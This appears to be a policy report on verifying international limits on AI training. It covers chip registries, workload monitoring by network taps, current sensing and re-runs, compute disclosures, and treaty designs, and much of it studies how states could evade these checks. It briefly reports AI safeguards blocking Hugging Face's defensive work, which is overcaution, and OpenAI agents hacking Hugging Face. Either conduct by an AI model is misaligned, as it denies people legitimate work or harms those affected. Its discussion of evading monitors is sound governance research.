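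Repairs would be a bigger problem for a cheating state. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. The state could install many spare chips and connections, but repair ships would still be visible from above. So would the ships that laid the power cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay them.

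Teague and colleagues conclude that a state hiding AI chips would do better to put them in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where technicians could walk in to make repairs and lorries could deliver the chips without attracting attention. Analysts might therefore learn more by following deliveries of chips and cooling equipment than by scanning the coast.

### People who know the secret

Even a well-hidden data centre needs people to build and run it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others, such as construction and maintenance workers.

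If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest raising the odds with rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between inspectors and staff. The regular meetings would let an employee speak up without arranging a suspicious private one.

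Assuming that each insider decides independently whether to talk overstates the chance that a state secret will leak, because a government can choose loyal people, watch them and punish anyone who talks. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, stayed largely hidden for some 15 years despite its huge staff. AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know, since it can already do much of an engineer's work. The threat of whistleblowers is therefore useful against cheating, but if an agreement relied on them alone, the other parties might learn of a 100-day training run years too late.

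Intelligence agencies do not need the suspect's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But smaller countries would have to trust what the agencies tell them. Baker and colleagues reply that a third country could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating. This is more reassuring about violations that either power would want to reveal than about false accusations or violations that both would rather ignore.

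### Old chips and chips from outside

A registry works best for chips that have not left the factory. Millions have already gone to buyers around the world, and no central body recorded where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch could match 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had traced only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings.

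Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s and one government controlled them all, it could carry out three runs of 10²⁷ at once. They probably have many owners, so this is an upper limit on what a secret project could do.

The missing chips would make up a smaller share of the total as companies built more. If the world's stock doubled and every new chip went into the registry, the missing million would fall from 5 percent of the stock to 2.5 percent. But better algorithms would let the missing chips train more capable models. Governments that expect to want an agreement one day therefore have good reason to start recording chip sales now.

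Secret new factories are a smaller worry at present. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a plant for leading AI chips in secret, because such plants are too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking ASML's machines would prevent secret production for years, though they warn that very capable AI could help a country find another way to make chips.

A country that stayed out of the agreement could build a chip factory openly. Its chips might be slower, but it could use more of them. With chips a tenth as fast as in the example above, the 10²⁷ run would need 2.9 million, while the 10²⁵ run would need only 29,000. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They treat this as a technical question and don't discuss how to get a government to agree, which is the harder problem when a country makes its own chips and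 distrusts the agreement's members.

### How long would it take to get ready?

The broadest assessment is by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. It deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
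- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Methods that would work under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The report estimates which agreements governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
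|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that governments could already verify mostly involve giving or sharing something, much as they have done with nuclear energy. A limit on training is harder to verify because it requires evidence about what chips are computing, and outsiders can learn little about that without the owner's help. Harack and colleagues think such a limit could be verified within a few years. One of their schemes would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted.

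These estimates are expert judgements, since nobody has tried the full system. They also depend on the five years of serious effort, and early spending was small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of monitoring device, enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each. For 2025, they reported an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware.

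## Checking what declared AI computers are used for

A complete list of the world's AI chips would not show what they were used for. An owner can use the same H100s to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors at a declared data centre have to check the owner's account of how it uses the chips, but the owner wants to keep its models, code and customers' data secret.

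How hard it is to check what declared chips are used for depends on the rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two kinds. An inference-only rule lets declared chips run approved models for users (inference) but bans all training. The other kind allows some training, for example up to 10²⁵ operations. Lui thinks the second kind would probably be harder to check, because inspectors must measure training as well as detect it, but it would let companies keep developing models below the limit.

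Under either rule, inspectors can start with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner records what its chips did, and inspectors check the records to see how many hours remain unexplained. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of 10²⁴, the strictest limit in the treaty proposals, but three months of unexplained hours at the same rate would be enough to exceed it.

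### Telling training from ordinary use

During training, chips constantly send each other corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full set of corrections is about 2 terabytes, at two bytes each. A thousand-word reply to a customer is about 6 kilobytes. A connection that carries 125 megabytes a second could send some 20,000 such replies a second, but would take more than four hours to send one of the many thousands of sets of corrections that a training run needs.

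Scher and Thiergart suggest building this difference into the data centre. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else, so they could serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run. On their own, 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days.

This method reveals very little about a developer's work, because inspectors check cables and switches and never see any code. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical monitoring of the site. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with much less communication between chips.

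Electric current is another clue to what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. Kimpson used a coil that senses current from outside the wire to record the GPU's supply for 23.4 hours, while the GPU sat idle, ran a model or trained one. Kimpson's software learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the software detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

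It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips.

The results also depend on honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the software signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which any inspector would notice. A recording that already contained forbidden work was more dangerous, because the software could then miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording or check it in some other way.

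In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by power use would be difficult if a government tried to disguise the work. Kimpson's experiment is a good reason to be more hopeful, but it tested disguises chosen by one researcher, and a government could spend years devising disguises.

Network traffic and electrical current cannot show why a chip is running a model. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and writing that text is inference. Inspectors need records of the work itself to find out whether the output is later used for training.

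### Re-running a sample of the work

The most detailed design for such records is a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. As Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, explains it, the check has five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the cables of the owner's servers.
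2. The taps calculate a hash of the data, the same kind of short code that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for records of drone attacks. Inspectors receive the hash, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The owner feeds that data into a sealed computing site. Equipment there confirms that the data produce the same hashes, repeats the work with the declared model and compares the results.
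5. The site releases only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on, such as whether an approved model did the work.

The inspectors already hold the hashes, so the owner cannot rewrite a record after learning which records they want to see. A successful check proves that the declared model produced the sampled data. If everything works, it reveals only the agreed answer.

Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work. Suppose 1 percent of the logged items break the rule, and the inspectors re-run 300 items chosen at random. Each item has a 99 percent chance of being innocent, so the chance of catching at least one violation is:

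1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The number of items inspectors need to re-run depends on the share that breaks the rule, and hardly at all on the size of the log. A sample of 300 works about as well for a hundred million items as for a hundred thousand. If the share were 0.1 percent, the inspectors would need to re-run about 3,000 items for the same chance of finding a violation, and at 0.01 percent they would need about 30,000.

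The calculation assumes that the log records everything the chips did, since inspectors cannot sample unrecorded work. It also assumes that the owner committed to the log before learning which entries the inspectors would choose, and that each entry represents the same amount of computing. If one entry could represent a month of training and another a single reply, a random sample of entries would almost always miss the training, so inspectors should sample chip-hours instead.

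Finally, the calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a violation. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one violation would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

Even 1 percent of a site's computing power can be a lot. At a site with 290,000 H100s, it is equivalent to 2,900 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

### When honest results do not match

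Re-running the same work on the same model can give a slightly different answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, and chips that do many sums at once may add them in a different order from one run to the next. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. In a language model, a difference like this can occasionally change a word, which then changes the rest of the reply.

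One solution is to measure how far the results differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used a trusted copy of the model to predict each token, or word fragment, of the output from the same starting conditions. If the declared model produced the output, the predictions should nearly always match it. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model from a heavily compressed version almost perfectly.

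*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) goes further by simulating the chip's rounding in software so that a re-run can match exactly, which would leave an owner fewer excuses for a mismatch. But faults would still occur. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of items a day, and if one honest item in 100,000 failed, a million checks a day would produce ten false accusations.

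Governments need a way to tell cheating from faults, because the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as cheating, and cheaters would go uncaught if they dismissed every mismatch as a fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. An owner might have to give up some secrecy to show that it didn't cheat, as the host of a chemical weapons challenge inspection might.

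Cryptography may eventually make many re-runs unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data in it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular response. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a backup until they mature. The proofs also don't cover responses that nobody submitted for proof, so inspectors would still need a complete log.

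### Looking for work that nobody logged

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is trying to make logs harder to falsify by overwriting a computer's memory and proving that nothing else remains in it. An inspector sends a starting number, which the computer uses to generate values until they fill the memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations. If the computer had kept other data, such as a partly trained model, some of the values would be missing.

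The time limit for an answer must be too short for the computer to recalculate a missing value. Amodo designed the task in *Memory Wipes* so that recreating a value would take at least 65,536 calculations. The firm's main processor could perform only 40,900 of them within the one-millisecond limit.

Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. It wiped more than 1,900 of roughly 2,000 megabytes of memory, and all of an attached drive. The firm then measured speeds on a server with H200s, a successor to the H100, and estimated from them that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. The disks take most of the time because they slow down after the first few gigabytes. Amodo's one-terabyte disk took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and a GB200 system has about 15 terabytes.

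These figures replaced earlier ones that had left out part of the security requirement. They also fall well short of the speed some researchers think necessary. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a check on inference could substantially slow secret training if it wiped memory every few minutes, accounted for more than 95 percent of all computation, or re-ran outputs so strictly that they had almost no room for hidden data. The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

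### Inspection hardware that neither side has to trust

The owner may worry that network taps built by the inspectors' government will send secrets abroad, and the inspectors may worry that taps built by the owner will produce false hashes. In Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's chips, because several simple devices from different suppliers calculate the same hashes and each side compares the results. The owner also receives a copy of everything that leaves the inspectors' tap, so it can check that the tap sent only hashes.

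Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will still have to monitor who enters the building and what equipment they touch, because no seal can yet reliably stop a highly capable government from tampering.

The location of the taps affects both cost and coverage. Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections between a chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, would be very difficult, but they consider taps on the network equipment between servers more practical. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can also add taps to existing data centres. The wider design should cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 290,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 10 percent is $870 million.

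The sealed site for re-running work could be a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software has an advantage over a human inspector there, because both sides can read a program before it runs and make sure it records only the agreed result, while a person may remember any secrets they see.

Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass without making it safer. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a partial solution. They inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without having to show each other the data.

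That demonstration suits regulators and companies that broadly trust each other. A neutral data centre for the United States and China would have to withstand attacks from both countries' state hackers, who are among the best in the world. Scher and Thiergart described mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order".

### Guarantees built into the chips

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it and can prove which program ran. A developer could use this to let an auditor examine a model without handing over a copy. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but should not be trusted with state secrets, because it was not designed to resist a determined attack by a great power.

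A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside a protective enclosure. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the chip is destroyed. The processor could confirm that the chip followed a rule without passing on the data, and could prevent some violations instead of reporting them later.

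Scher and Thiergart again estimated that a version added to existing chips would take less than two years to develop. An inspector would still need to know that the secure processor had no hidden flaw. That is particularly hard to establish when the chip's maker is in a rival country, which is why Cankaya's design does not require advanced chips that both sides trust.

### From prototypes to working data centres

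In 2026, work has moved from designs to trials with real servers. Besides the memory wipes, Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification tools on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team" attacks the tools, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Independent tests are much better evidence than a toolmaker's own demonstration, because the toolmaker has a strong incentive to choose attacks that it can stop.

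That red team is one example of government funding for the field. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms for re-running work have advanced considerably. But when Amodo graded the field's progress, it rated the security of the servers that would do the re-running "not on track", and gave the same grade to physical security, audits and assurance that taps are correctly installed. Red-teaming of re-runs had not started. These gaps are serious because even a mathematically perfect re-run is useless if someone has tampered with the tap that supplied the data.

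In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking on them with inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking workloads are not ready to deploy. Confirming that a data centre is switched off is much easier than finding out what its computers are calculating. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make such a treaty much less expensive.

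### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Companies could start with a simpler check that needs no special hardware. On November 10, 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures" (VCAD) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to each purpose, and outside auditors would check the reports. According to Lifland, the auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the report, and that there is none they cannot see. Nuclear inspectors have long made the same two checks, which they call correctness and completeness.

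A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out the procedure. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code and data. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, since a new chip does more computation per hour than an old one. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

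Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing away from research that makes models more capable. They give a hypothetical example of what the disclosures might look like before and after such a change.

| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
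| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also estimate the effect of a stricter cap of 15 percent on capabilities work. A company would have strong reasons to cheat on such a cap, and Dean and Larsen (2026) argue on the proposal's website that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify compliance with it. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, but no audit has yet tested this estimate.

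If the error is 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company that reported 15 percent could really be using 21 percent for capabilities work, 40 percent more than the cap allows. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the excess would be 60,000 chips, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the error is instead 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9 percent, and the excess would be 9,000 chips.

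On the first reading, a regulator that wanted to guarantee a limit of 15 percent on capabilities work would have to require companies to report no more than 9 percent. The disclosure would still be useful. A company that had cut its capabilities work from 66 percent to 15 could prove that it had made a very large reduction, since even with the worst error its share would be 21 percent.

Sorting the work by purpose may be harder than counting it. For example, a study of how a model reasons could make the model safer and also show how to make it more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work as capabilities research, but they admit that a precise definition is difficult and that they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 other projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10 percent of the computing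 in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 1 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be only 26 percent. Readers would then have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own short description.

The company's executives might also lie. To discourage this, Larsen and Dean propose putting the disclosures first into the safety frameworks that California requires, and later into financial reports or other documents where a false statement carries a real penalty. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves.

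Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development needs this information, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored computers. Cankaya, however, thinks a total or a percentage is too crude for an agreement between rival states. A report that 51 percent of computing went to customers does not show which models served them or whether anyone used one for a forbidden purpose. Both can be right, because the shares could show whether a company had slowed down, but checking a rule about particular models would require evidence from individual jobs.

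Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. This could become real oversight of one company, but China's government would still have to trust the evaluators' account unless it could draw its own samples from records Anthropic had committed to in advance.

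## What should come first: agreement, national rules or verification

Engineers have built prototypes that can check some of what happens inside an AI data centre, but no government has agreed to let another use them. People who want international limits on AI disagree about the next step. Some would start with small agreements and tighten them over time. Others would finish the verification tools before asking governments to sign anything. A third group would have each country regulate its own companies first and connect the rules later. The Trump administration wants no international regime.

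### Small agreements first

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presented the UN Security Council with a gradual approach. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei would start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

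The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this approach, because a convention that set no limits led to binding cuts within two years. Countries would also give up little by accepting Amodei's example, since nearly all of them have already renounced biological weapons.

The new ban would be easy to agree on partly because it would change so little. A government with a secret germ weapons programme could sign it as easily as the Soviet Union signed the old one. Small agreements can also fail to lead to larger ones. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for 12 years without agreeing on a single prohibition, and they may not have that much time with AI. At the slower end of the UN panel's range, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 39-fold in the 37 months between the Bletchley Declaration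 and December 2026.

### Verification first

Many people want verification tools ready before talks begin, because a government that limited its own companies would otherwise have only other governments' promises to do the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

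The signatories asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. This probably brought in people who would not have signed a call to stop, but it also meant that signing committed nobody to anything. The signatories also left much undecided, as their personal comments show. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

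Early technical work can help negotiations, as it did for the test-ban treaty, where negotiators had a tested network ready to adopt. But thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. Better tools remove one reason for refusing to sign, but a government that dislikes limits can always say the tools need more work.

Engineers also need to know roughly what rule they will have to check, because a ban on all training and a cap on its size require different tools. So some negotiation over the rules has to happen while engineers are still developing those tools.

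### National rules first

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the proposal for compute disclosures, has considered putting either international agreement or national rules first. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries coordinate before any of them regulates AI seriously at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that it may be better in practice for the United States to start with its own companies. They had worked on the idea for less than a week and called it tentative.

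Lifland and colleagues' best argument is that the American government already has power over most of the leading companies. They think it could order those companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so the government has some of the power it would need. They also expect American restraint to slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker American models to "distil", which means training their own models on another model's output.

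They list four possible rules:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research.
- Companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
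- Companies keep the risk they create below a set level, as judged by independent assessors.

The rule on computing shares would leave at most 5 percent for unpublished work on more capable models. Unlike with compute disclosures, auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would have to give the results to its competitors.

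Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of the four if the government does it well, but it would be the hardest to apply. Their example is a limit of 1 percent per month on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing such a disaster. The assessors would have no reliable way to tell 1 percent from 3 percent. Lifland and colleagues admit that judgements of risk are subjective, which makes this rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

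The main objection to starting with national rules is that China might take the lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, the lead would be gone in about seven months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much it does.

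National rules also give other governments little assurance, since they would have to trust American auditors. This problem is easier to fix. If American companies had to keep tamper-proof records for their own regulator, foreign inspectors could later sample the same records.

### The case against any regime

In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The strongest argument for this position is that an equal limit hurts the leader most. The United States would give up a lead it might keep, while China would give up only the chance of catching up. If China then cheated, the United States would have given up its lead without getting Chinese restraint in return.

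Some critics worry more about who would hold power under a regime. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July. As Roytburg reports, Delangue told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. He thinks control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken for safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

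These worries have some basis in the proposals. Extensive testing costs a rich company relatively little but might keep a small rival out of the market. Some proposals would go further and let only one international laboratory build the most powerful models, much as the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear plants under one authority.

But doing without a regime would not spread power more evenly. The United States already has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and the winner of an unregulated race might have far more control than any inspectorate would have. A seven-month lead leaves American companies little time to stop and deal with a dangerous result. An accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans whichever country was ahead. The Trump administration seems to accept this, because it proposed a system for the two countries to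 warn each other about AI incidents.

### What would trigger the limits?

Most treaty proposals use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models to regulate. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip could reach the lowest threshold in about 29 days, so inspectors would have to account for anyone who owned one. At the highest, they could concentrate on sites with thousands of chips. Lower thresholds leave a wider margin of safety as algorithms improve, but compliance with them is close to impossible to verify.

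Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Any developer planning a model above the treaty's threshold would face audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Developers of safe models could continue development, which should make the treaty easier to accept than a ban.

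The decision to pause is the weak point. The review quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. A high score does not prove danger either, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, would look for evidence that could persuade anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with AI help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. With today's tests, the result could depend largely on who has to prove the case, because few companies could prove safety and few governments could prove danger in time.

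*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would reduce the need to judge individual models. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, whatever the model's test results, and prohibit some kinds of research. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. Enforcing these rules would require far more intrusive checks, including on what researchers are working on, and the rules would also stop work that might have been harmless.

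### How would the limits end?

Countries may hesitate to accept a limit if they don't know when it will be lifted, and most proposals give little detail on this. Finke examined earlier treaties on subjects from battleships to climate change and found that none defined the point at which it would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set rules for members that wanted to leave early.

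MIRI's draft would keep its limits until experts broadly agreed that they knew how to align superintelligent AI, that is, make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finke argues that such tests are difficult because governments may care about different risks than experts do, such as unemployment, and may not want a council to decide when their companies can resume work. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to influence the decision.

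Finke would start with a fixed term instead. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue, and members could then raise the limit in steps. A date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents. But as Finke acknowledges, developers could use the term to buy chips and prepare to train much larger models the day it ended. Governments would also sign before they knew the conditions for lifting the limit.

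Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait longer might fall behind. The short notice would also help a member that wanted to escape the agreement's limits legally. It would already have chips and buildings, so it could start a 100-day training run as soon as the notice expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar provision with three months' notice, which North Korea has used.

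| Proposal | What triggers the limits | Who verifies | How the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | Training above a set amount of compute brings audits, and unacceptable risk brings a pause | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause would presumably last until the risk was acceptable |
| MIRI's draft | The agreement bans all training above 10²⁴ operations | A technical body set up by the members, which tracks chips and their use | Experts agree that alignment methods work |
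| AI Futures Project's options | The government acts as models approach dangerous capabilities | Independent auditors with access to the companies | The government adjusts the limits, and international rules replace them if possible |
| Finke's agreement | A cap on training compute applies from the start | Finke leaves this to other work | A fixed term ends, and a new organisation sets conditions for going further |

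Lifland and colleagues think their national options could also work internationally with some changes, which would let Plan A use the same kinds of limit. All of the designs would let AI keep improving in some way. Finke points out that even a strict cap on training compute would not stop progress, because developers would still find better algorithms and data.

### Would companies slow down by themselves?

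By mid-September 2026, after an essay by Amodei, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments on a possible slowdown. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses those commitments. Later that month, Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. His statement weakens the industry's usual claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Roytburg names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as one leader who did not back the others' position.

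A company that slows down alone may just lose customers to a rival, and competition law may stop rivals from agreeing on a common pace. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has slowed down, so Dean and Larsen want audited disclosures of how companies use their computing power. They estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster, and would use it to put a treaty in place, either Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

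US President Trump was not persuaded. The day after the Security Council meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

### Three summits between Trump and Xi

Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials were discussing them with China. He and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University credited the Beijing meeting with making talks on AI more pragmatic. American and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024 under Joe Biden, but no regular talks followed.

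US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on September 20, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

The leaders approved the idea later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' very short official texts. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text has the same two items, but puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and uses the term AI rather than "super intelligence". Yet Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super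 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

The two texts do not define an incident, so it is unclear, for instance, whether the United States would have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

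The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better comparison for the AI channel than their 1963 hotline, which some people have cited. Under the agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise was specific enough for one side to accuse the other of breaking it. The AI channel could come to include a similarly precise duty to report, but a government could still keep an incident secret.

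### What happened in November?

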